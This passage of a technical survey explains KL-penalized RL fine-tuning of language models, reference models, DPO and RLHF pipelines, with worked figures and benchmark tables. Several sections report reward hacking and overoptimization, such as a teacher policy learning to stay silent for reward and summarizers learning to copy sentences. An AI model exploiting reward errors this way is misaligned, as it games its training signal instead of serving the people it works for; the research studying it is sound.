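Changes within a group can only add to the total, so the first two terms set a minimum. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) applies the same minimum to responses sorted into any number of classes. The minimum is $\log(1/p)$ at $q=1$ and infinite at $p=0$, so a policy with a finite penalty cannot do anything the reference model never does.

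If the starting model rarely produces the good behaviour, a developer can lower $\beta$, but this weakens the protection against everything else the reward favours. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the same extra reward of 1 to a flawed behaviour that appears once in 10,000 responses. If the good behaviour starts at 0.1% of responses, making it nine times as common as ordinary responses requires $\beta\approx 0.11$, and the flaw then appears in about one response in 12. If it starts at 20%, $\beta\approx 0.28$ is enough, and the flaw appears in about one response in 2,200.

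All these figures describe the optimum, which RL can't reach if the policy never samples the behaviour.

### Anchoring to a base model or an SFT model

The choice of reference model determines which changes to the policy are penalized. A base model might answer a question like an assistant 1% of the time and otherwise just continue the text. Making it answer every time requires a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats from the base model, which reduces the reward by 0.92 at $\beta=0.2$ without improving the answers. If SFT has already raised the rate to 95% and the SFT model is the reference, the same change requires only 0.05 nats. Almost all of the divergence that the penalty allows can then go toward improving the answers, and the developer can use a stronger penalty.

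The disadvantage of anchoring to the SFT model is that the KL penalty discourages the policy from recovering anything SFT suppressed. If SFT cut the probability of an unusual but correct solution method from 1% to 0.01%, a policy that always uses that method must diverge from the SFT model by at least 9.2 nats, compared with 4.6 from the base model. The base model is the better anchor for such a method, provided the policy can still find it. A developer could in principle start from the SFT model and anchor to the base, since the starting policy and the reference model can be different networks, as in the robot study that guided OpenVLA with a more fully trained model.

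### Protection against a learned reward

In RLHF the anchor mainly guards against errors in the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage such errors do. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and supplied the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments, and optimized GPT-3 policies against these proxies after SFT. The gold score rose at the start and later fell, even though training was still pushing up the proxy's score. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ measured from the initial policy, two curves fitted the gold score well:

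$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and the RL curve at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Optimizing past the peak makes the responses worse by the gold standard. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner.

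The explicit penalty, though popular, did not change the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, and Gao and colleagues compare its effect to stopping training early. It also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at the same divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, it suggests that a small divergence protects the policy however the developer achieves it. However, stopping early would not have preserved the Minecraft agent's unused skills.

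*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) compares an exact reward with a learned one on the same arithmetic puzzles. With the exact reward and no KL penalty, PPO kept improving the policy. With the learned reward model, performance rose for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, because the policy began producing responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. A strong KL penalty blocked learning, while a weak one still let performance drop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' RL curve to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, which shows that these methods can also overoptimize.

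How far a policy can safely move should depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the relation for an idealized case in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

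$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\rho M)\}},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Budget beyond the logarithmic term can't raise this limit, and spending it risks over-optimization. Taking $\rho=0.01$ for illustration, 10,000 comparisons support about 5.3 nats and a million support about 9.9. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

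Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt and found the best gold score that any amount of best-of-$N$ selection could reach. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fit that peak almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of its variation. The square root's advantage was clearer with the larger proxies. They got similar results when they approximated the optimum $\pi^*$ directly by reweighting the samples by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy's score. However, they trained no policy with RL and used a gold model in place of human judges. The experiments tested how the peak grows with data but did not test the recommended KL budget, which still rests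 on the theory.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A small KL divergence limits how often the policy departs from the reference model, but a rare departure can still have a large effect on average reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as true utility plus error and ask what happens when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. In that case, they prove, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward, a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes, and no more utility than the reference model. (The last part assumes that utility itself is light-tailed.)

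The construction raises the combined probability of responses with rewards above some level $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. Suppose $c=10$ and the reference model's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. At $t=1{,}000$, the policy produces such responses 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.15 nats. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, the same gain requires a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the reference model's reward instead exceeded $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the gain would require about 10 nats at either level.

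Heavy tails also make the sum $Z$ in the formula for the optimum infinite for every $\beta$, so the objective has no best policy and the Bayesian posterior doesn't exist.

Kwa and colleagues prove, by contrast, that weakening the penalty raises utility without limit when the error and the utility are light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they show with a counterexample that it can't simply be replaced by the weaker assumption that the error averages zero at every level of utility. If only mediocre responses have large errors, selecting for reward can still yield no gain in utility.

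Their measurements suggest that current reward models have light tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, and also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

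A developer can avoid this failure by bounding the reward, and a pass-or-fail check is already bounded. But bounds can sometimes do harm, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a trading agent whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its rewards were clipped, it would have no reason to account for huge gains or losses. Kwa and colleagues also note that their theorem shows only that bad policies exist near the reference model, and that actual training may not find them. Gao and colleagues' policies did deteriorate, however. If their reward models had light tails like the open ones, the likely reason is that error and utility were not independent.

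### An anchor that is only an imitation

Even a reliable penalty keeps the policy close to a model of the demonstrators rather than to the demonstrators themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. Suppose people never take a certain action and their imitator gives it a probability of 1%. By the measure used in imitation training, the imitator is close to the people. But a policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator and infinite KL divergence from the people.

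Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about its demonstrators and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that matches it until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to pursuing reward.
2. The second program is only slightly longer, so it starts with a fixed fraction of the first one's weight.
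3. The two have made identical predictions about all the data so far, so no amount of past data has changed that fraction.
4. When the event occurs, an RL policy can follow the switched hypothesis and pay for the switch once.

If the switch takes 20 extra bits of code, the hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight, and switching adds at most $\log 2^{20}\approx 13.9$ nats to the policy's KL divergence from the imitator, however long the policy runs. This is the $\log(1/p)$ from the worked example, where $p$ is now the weight the imitator still gives the hypothesis. More demonstrations help very little, because they only make simple unprecedented events slightly harder to find.

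No one can run such an imitator, and the danger also depends on a policy that can find near-optimal strategies and a reward for which those strategies are harmful. Cohen and colleagues therefore tried a small version with Mixtral, an open base model. The policy played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference model. The reward was how positive the student's replies were, on a scale from 0 to 1. They had trouble tuning an ordinary penalty, so they built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

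With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 10-nat policy's in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat policy's in 88.7%. A budget of 10 nats is enough for a policy to always do something that the reference does in about one in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers behave like this even that often. Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget did not make the silence less frequent, so a low divergence per token is weak evidence that the policy still behaves like the reference.

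The experiment supports the claim that RL can steer an imitator into a simple pattern without moving it far from its original policy. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that near-optimal strategies are usually simple, which the theorem also requires. The reward was also plainly faulty, since it gave half marks for silence.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis allows. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, any policy that stays within a given KL budget of this imitator also stays within that budget of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The remedy also conflicts with posterior behavioural cloning, which adds probability where demonstrations are thin. The pessimistic imitator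 removes probability there, because an action missing from the recordings might be one that the demonstrator would never take.

### Reasoning training without the penalty

Several recipes for training reasoning models have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning may move far from its starting point anyway, which makes the restriction unnecessary. It also replaces the reward model with a verifiable reward to avoid reward hacking. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the policy diverges substantially under GRPO despite the penalty, and that keeping a copy of the reference model is not worth the computation. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in removing the penalty. Lambert's *Q&A 3* quotes the technical report for GLM-5, a 2026 model, as removing it "to accelerate RL improvement".

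These reasons are not equally strong. A check with a maximum score of 1 rules out the heavy-tailed failure, and an accurate check has no learned errors to exploit. Lambert broadly accepts this explanation for dropping the penalty. The policy moves a long way even with the penalty, but this shows only that the penalty was too weak to hold it at the setting used. DAPO's published comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the penalty either. It follows a run from 30% to 50% on AIME 2024 as the team adds five other changes.

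Practice is also less uniform than the list suggests. Lambert notes that DeepSeek-R1 kept a KL term, and *Logic-RL* (2025) kept one towards its SFT model. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, compares training with and without a small KL penalty when the reward can only partly verify actions. Removing the penalty sharply reduced the randomness of the policy's choices. With the penalty, scores on recorded steps also better predicted which checkpoints would complete tasks online.

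The formula for the optimum explains the loss of randomness. If every correct answer earns 1, the penalized optimum multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor, so their proportions stay as they were in the reference model. Without the penalty ($\beta=0$), a policy that always gives the same correct solution scores as well as one that varies its solutions, so nothing in the objective keeps the policy from losing its randomness.

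Other parts of the recipe still slow the drift. With the common clipping setting of 0.2, the incentive to raise a token's probability disappears once that probability has grown by 20% within a batch, for example from 0.01 to 0.012. DAPO raised the upper limit to 28% because the 20% limit held back rare tokens while barely restricting common ones. These limits apply to each batch separately, so the policy can still move far from its starting point. At 28% per batch, a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 16 batches. Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that PPO's built-in restraint on each update seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why.

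DAPO also uses a low learning rate and reduces the reward for answers longer than 16,384 tokens, with the full deduction at 20,480. The starting policy still constrains training, because dropping the KL penalty makes a rare correct answer easier to reinforce once it has appeared but does not make it appear any sooner.

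## Why preference training began with demonstrations

In RLHF, the reference model has usually already been trained to imitate demonstrations. The standard pipeline has three steps: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on responses that people wrote, training a reward model on people's comparisons of the model's samples, and RL against that reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Only the last two steps use people's preferences, so it isn't obvious why a developer should pay for the first. The reasons for including it changed as pretrained models improved.

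### When random text earned nothing

In 2015, reinforcement learning for text often started from a network with random weights. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained small networks to write headlines, translate German into English and caption images. The reward measured how much the finished text overlapped with a version written by a person. For translations and captions, the reward was BLEU, which combines the matches for sequences of one to four words. For headlines, it was ROUGE-2, the share of two-word sequences in the human version that also appear in the output.

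Random text almost never scores on either measure. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a random pair of words matches a particular pair about once in 100 million tries. Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge from random weights in a reasonable time. Next-word training cut the network's perplexity, roughly the number of plausible next words at each step, from about 10,000 to about 50. For a ten-word headline, that reduces the plausible sequences from $10^{40}$ to about $10^{17}$. That is still too many to search, but the reward gives partial credit, so the network can learn from a few matching phrases.

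The MIXER method moves gradually from imitation to RL. After next-word training, RL applies only to the last two or three words of each sentence, while the imitation loss still covers the rest. Each later round extends RL by another two or three words until it covers the whole sentence. Training did not make progress when the two losses were mixed without this schedule.

MIXER raised scores from 13.0 to 16.2 on headlines, from 17.7 to 20.7 on translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 on captions. But the gains were specific to the measure used in training. A headline model trained to maximize ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the 8.2 of the model trained only by imitation. Word overlap is a poor measure of quality, which is one reason later researchers asked people to judge the output instead.

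### Starting from a pretrained model

MIXER shows that RL on text needs a working language model to start from, but not that the model needs demonstrations of the task. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) could test the two requirements separately in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* because they started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which already wrote fluent text. They trained a reward model on people's choices of the best of four samples, then used PPO with a KL penalty to train the policy.

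In two of the tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. It had some extra training on books, but saw no examples chosen for the style. After it was trained on 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's for 88% of passages in the cheerful task and 86% in the descriptive one. Language models are already trained to continue text, so the model's first samples were worth comparing.

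For summaries, the researchers started RL both from the pretrained model and from a model that had first gone through SFT on human-written summaries. The table covers summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. Each ROUGE score is the average of three versions of the measure, and the researchers checked accuracy themselves on 30 summaries per model and dataset.

| Measure | SFT only | RL from the pretrained model | SFT, then RL |
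|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, posts | 11.9 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| ROUGE, news | 31.1 | 28.7 | 31.6 |
| Accurate summaries, posts | 8 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries, news | 19 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Whole sentences copied, posts | not given | 71% | 6% |
| Whole sentences copied, news | not given | 98% | 30% |

SFT followed by RL produced summaries with higher ROUGE scores, but labelers preferred those from RL applied directly to the pretrained model for 80% of posts and 74% of news articles. The model trained without SFT had learned to copy sentences from the source. Labelers even preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Labelers were instructed to penalize inaccuracy, but the instructions did not mention copying.

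The labelers had good reason to prefer the copied summaries, which were far more accurate. But their preference can't settle which starting point is better, because the researchers wanted something other than copying. The experiment does show that the demonstrations changed which solution RL reached, though the reason is less clear. Before RL, the pretrained and SFT models reproduced the first three words of the source about equally often (1.3% and 1.5% of posts, 10.4% and 9.4% of articles), so neither had a head start in copying on this narrow measure.

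### Whose samples the reward model learns from

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of text generated by some policy. Ziegler and colleagues collected this text in two ways. In the offline version, people compared only samples from the original model. In the online version, they kept comparing new samples as the policy changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times.

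Collecting labels online rather than offline made no difference for the two styles. For summaries, labelers preferred the online policy to the offline one on 64% of posts and 65% of articles when each was trained with 60,000 labels. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for posts.) Noise may explain part of this, since a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of posts. The online system was hard to debug, and bad labels went unnoticed until it was too late. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model fixed during each round of RL.

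Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed that advice and put SFT first. Their SFT model, trained on people's own summaries of their Reddit posts, produced initial samples for labelers to compare. It also supplied the starting weights for the policy and the reward model, and served as the reference model. For a post $x$, a preferred summary $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the reward model $r$ minimizes

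$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A gap of 2 between the scores, for example, corresponds to an 88% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring summary. Only the gap matters, so the scores have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues also used the demonstrations to set one, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

The policy starts by producing outputs like those in the comparisons, where the reward model is most reliable, and the KL penalty slows its move away from them. As the researchers weakened the penalty, labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. ROUGE also became less useful as the policy changed, agreeing with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between SFT samples but only about 50%,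 or chance, of those between samples from the RL policies.

They also gave the critic its own network so that its early updates would not damage the policy. Such updates may have ruined some of Jena and colleagues' cloned policies.

Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RL policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries, which explain about a third of the gap between RL and SFT for the 6.7-billion-parameter models. Stiennon and colleagues also couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality new demonstrations, so a developer can't use the result to decide which kind of data to buy.

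### Demonstrations for a general assistant

A summarizer has one format to learn. A general assistant must first learn that a prompt is a request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, include an example in which someone asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story-writing assignments. (They picked the prompt to make the point, but not the reply.)

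Comparing two replies that don't attempt the task wastes a labeler's time. Suppose a base model attempts the task 10% of the time. Only 1% of random pairs then contain two attempts, 18% contain one, and 81% contain none. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the rate to 95%, about 90% of pairs contain two attempts, so 10,000 comparisons yield about 9,000 judgments about which attempt is better, instead of 100. Pairs with one attempt could teach the reward model to favour attempts, but a few demonstrations more directly teach the base model to attempt the task.

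Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and built three datasets:

- about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for SFT
- 33,000 prompts for the reward model, each with 4 to 9 responses for a contractor to rank, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt
- 31,000 prompts for RL, with no human labels

Most of the ranked responses came from SFT models, and some came from RL policies.

The demonstrations also helped produce the prompts. People rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so contractors wrote the first prompts. OpenAI then offered customers early models trained on some of the demonstrations, and those customers' requests made up most of the reward model's prompts and all of the RL prompts.

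The SFT model was not needed as a starting point for the reward model. The final reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language tasks, and starting from the SFT model or plain GPT-3 gave similar results.

### Choosing the SFT checkpoint

The SFT models' loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues still trained them for 16 passes because both the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving. They chose the final checkpoint by its reward-model score, which predicted human preferences better than the held-out loss did. One plausible reason is that the loss penalizes a model for being confident in a good answer that the demonstrator worded differently.

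But RL didn't start from this checkpoint. For that, they trained separate models for two passes, mixed in 10% pretraining data, and chose those with low loss on both held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text. They also tried one pass, and mixtures with 0% or 50% pretraining data. The 10% mixture stood out, though the final policies did not seem very sensitive to the choice. The listed variants don't include the 16-pass model, so the paper doesn't show whether the SFT model people liked best would also have been the best start for RL.

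### Mixing pretraining back in

RL made the model worse at several standard language tests. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues added next-token training on GPT-3's original data to every RL update:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big].$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every RL attempt. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the models trained this way. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models without worked examples in the prompt. The SFT scores come from the 16-pass model, so the SFT and RL scores aren't an exact before-and-after comparison.

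| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RL | RL with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The pretraining data recovered most of the performance lost on reading comprehension and translation. It recovered little on DROP, where most of the decline had already appeared in the SFT model.

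Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining data. When the researchers used GPT-3 itself as the reference for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and raised $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times the usual value, the test scores still did not fully recover and the reward fell sharply. A likely explanation is that the penalty applies only to the policy's responses to the RL prompts, which rarely resemble these tests. The pretraining data covers a much wider range of text.

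### What people preferred

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A better measure of what the preference stage added is the comparison between the largest InstructGPT and the SFT model of the same size, which InstructGPT won 73% of the time.

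The kind of demonstration mattered as well. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. These models won 30% and 27% of comparisons with the SFT model, which was trained on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The public collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and question answering, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

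SFT for the largest model used 0.13% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3, and RL used 1.6%. The main cost of SFT was therefore paying contractors to write demonstrations.

### A prompt instead of demonstrators

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) avoided most of the work of writing demonstrations by using context distillation. The team put a prompt designed to elicit helpful, honest and harmless behaviour before each text in a large set and recorded a pretrained 52-billion-parameter model's next-token probabilities. They then trained models of all sizes to match those probabilities without the prompt, using KL divergence as the loss. Half the texts came from the pretraining data, and the other half were StackExchange questions formatted as conversations, with a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply.

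*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the term knowledge distillation for training on a teacher's log-probabilities over many possible tokens. Here the largest student learned from a prompted copy of itself, while the smaller students learned from a bigger model. For the largest student, the method could make assistant-like behaviour the default but could not add skills beyond those the prompt could already bring out. Context distillation was enough to start preference training, so the first stage doesn't require people to write example answers. The team also refreshed its comparisons about once a week with samples from newer models, which kept the reward model's data close to the current policy.

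### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives it from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^*=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Solving for the reward gives

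$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The term with $Z$ is impossible to compute in practice, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. It cancels when this expression replaces the reward in the reward model's loss, which leaves

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

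DPO uses a supervised loss on a fixed set of preference pairs, so training needs no reward model, critic or sampling. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports results similar to or better than PPO's with almost no hyperparameter tuning.

The reference model remains because the implied reward measures how far the policy has moved from it. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$ on every pair. Deleting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the formula would in effect anchor the policy to uniformly random text. Some later variants, such as SimPO, drop the reference model but change the rest of the loss to compensate.

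In DPO, the reference model is usually an SFT model, ideally the one that produced the preference pairs. When that model isn't available, the DPO paper's recipe is to run SFT on the preferred responses first and use the result as the reference. Training therefore still begins with demonstrations, which in this case are the preferred responses.

Preference pairs from a different policy cause trouble because the loss depends only on the two responses in each pair. Suppose the reference gives both responses a probability of 2%, and training reduces the preferred one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.02%. At $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, even though the preferred response has become half as likely. Almost 3% of the probability has moved to other responses, and the loss doesn't depend on whether they are any good. Later pairs are likely to cover some of these other responses if the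 pairs resemble what the policy writes, but if the pairs came from a very different model, the policy's own typical responses may never appear in the data.

### Why offline training needs broader data

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024), by Yuda Song and colleagues, formalizes this as a theorem about coverage. Both methods it studies start from the same fixed set of human comparisons. In this paper, "online" means only that RL samples from the current policy and scores the samples with the learned reward model, whereas Ziegler and colleagues used the word for collecting new human labels.

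Song and colleagues measure coverage by the ratio of a response's probability under a policy to its probability under the data distribution. Global coverage requires a limit on this ratio for every possible policy, including one that always gives the same bizarre reply. Partial coverage requires a limit only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. They prove that offline methods like DPO need global coverage to guarantee the best policy, while partial coverage is enough for online RL.

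The KL penalty explains the difference. It limits how far the best policy can be from the reference, as it did for Foster and colleagues' coverage coefficient. With learned rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy's divergence from the reference is at most 10 nats, so policies further away can be ignored. Online RL enforces this limit by measuring the penalty on the policy's own samples. DPO's derivation includes the same penalty, but its loss is computed only on responses in the dataset, so a policy can fit every preference pair and still put much of its probability on responses the reference would never produce.

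The proof assumes that the learned reward, explicit in RLHF and implicit in DPO, is accurate on average over the data, and that online RL finds the best policy for its objective. The negative result shows that a bad policy can fit the preference pairs well, but it doesn't show that training from a sensible SFT model will produce one. No realistic dataset has useful global coverage of language, yet DPO often works, presumably because training starts at the reference policy and stops before the policy has moved very far.

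The paper's remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), keeps DPO's loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabeled samples from the policy. HyPO outperformed DPO, as expected if unchecked drift outside the data were part of the problem.

In 2025, Jack Lanchantin and colleagues reported a broader test in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They compared DPO on a fixed set of responses with versions of DPO and GRPO that kept sampling from the policy as it changed, using mathematics and general instructions. The versions with fresh samples performed about equally well, and all clearly beat offline DPO, so DPO's loss is not the main reason offline DPO did worse. Unlike in HyPO, however, the fresh samples were also scored, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from better coverage and how much from additional feedback.

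## The same preference training from base, warm-started and instruction-tuned models

Song and colleagues compared algorithms that share a starting policy. Measuring what the starting policy contributes requires changing it while keeping the reward model, prompts and algorithm fixed. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) came close to this in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. To test whether a chat model answers better if it first writes out a plan, they trained base, warm-started and instruction-tuned versions of two models against one reward model, so their results also show how much the starting policy matters.

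### Three starts and one reward model

The two models were Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, and Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba. RL began from three versions of each:

- the base model, with a fixed introduction to a conversation between a user and an assistant instead of any fine-tuning
- the base model after a warm start
- the released Instruct model after the same SFT

The SFT used about 6,000 prompts from Tülu 3, an open collection of post-training data, with responses generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The RL stage used GRPO on about 7,500 other prompts, drawn from real users' conversations. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preference data, scored them. Training made one pass through the prompts in 120 steps, with a KL penalty weight of 0.001.

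Every run had an ordinary RLHF version, in which the model answered directly, and a version using reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), in which the model first wrote a reasoning trace and the reward model scored only the answer. For the RLMT warm start, the researchers prompted Gemini to write simulated traces with its responses, because its own reasoning isn't accessible. The warm start for ordinary RLHF used the same responses without the traces.

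The table gives the average score on three chat benchmarks judged by language models. WildBench scores range from −100 to 100, and AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard V2 scores range from 0 to 100.

| Start | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Before RL, with trace | After RL, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | −28.4 | 9.8 | −28.7 | 15.6 |
| Llama warm-started | 7.1 | 32.1 | 11.5 | 35.4 |
| Llama Instruct plus SFT | 18.5 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.0 |
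| Qwen base | −19.8 | 23.5 | −20.8 | 29.0 |
| Qwen warm-started | 12.0 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 34.7 |
| Qwen Instruct plus SFT | 17.1 | 31.8 | 21.1 | 39.2 |

The base models gained the most but still finished lowest. In ordinary RLHF, Llama's base model gained 38 points and Qwen's gained 43, while their Instruct models gained 17 and 15. RLHF closed a little under half of the initial gap between Llama's base and Instruct models, leaving a gap of 26 points. For Qwen, it closed more than three quarters of the gap, leaving about 8 points.

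After RLHF, the warm-started models scored within 4 points of the models that started from Instruct. Both groups trained first on the same 6,000 demonstrations, so the company's post-training pipeline added little to the final scores on these benchmarks.

RL could improve even the base models because a learned reward model rarely gives two responses the same score. GRPO can therefore reinforce the least bad of eight bad answers, which it could not do if a pass-or-fail check failed all eight.

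### What the average hides

Much of the base models' gain comes from learning to answer at all. On WildBench, a judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 and gives −100 for "much worse" and −50 for "worse". Llama's base model started at −87.6, so the judge must have found most of its responses much worse. WildBench also has twice the range of the other two benchmarks, so it dominates the average. On ArenaHard, Llama's base model gained only 3.7 points, compared with 11.2 for the warm-started model and 10.0 for Instruct.

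Results on individual benchmarks after ordinary RLHF are more mixed. A model judge assigns the creative writing score, and MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge.

| Start | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard V2 | Creative writing | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | −4.8 | 29.8 | 4.5 | 47.5 | 55.2 |
| Llama warm-started | 33.2 | 46.7 | 16.3 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Llama Instruct plus SFT | 42.0 | 45.6 | 19.9 | 83.6 | 71.7 |
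| Qwen base | 13.4 | 48.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen warm-started | 28.9 | 51.0 | 13.1 | 60.9 | 72.8 |
| Qwen Instruct plus SFT | 37.4 | 41.6 | 16.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 |

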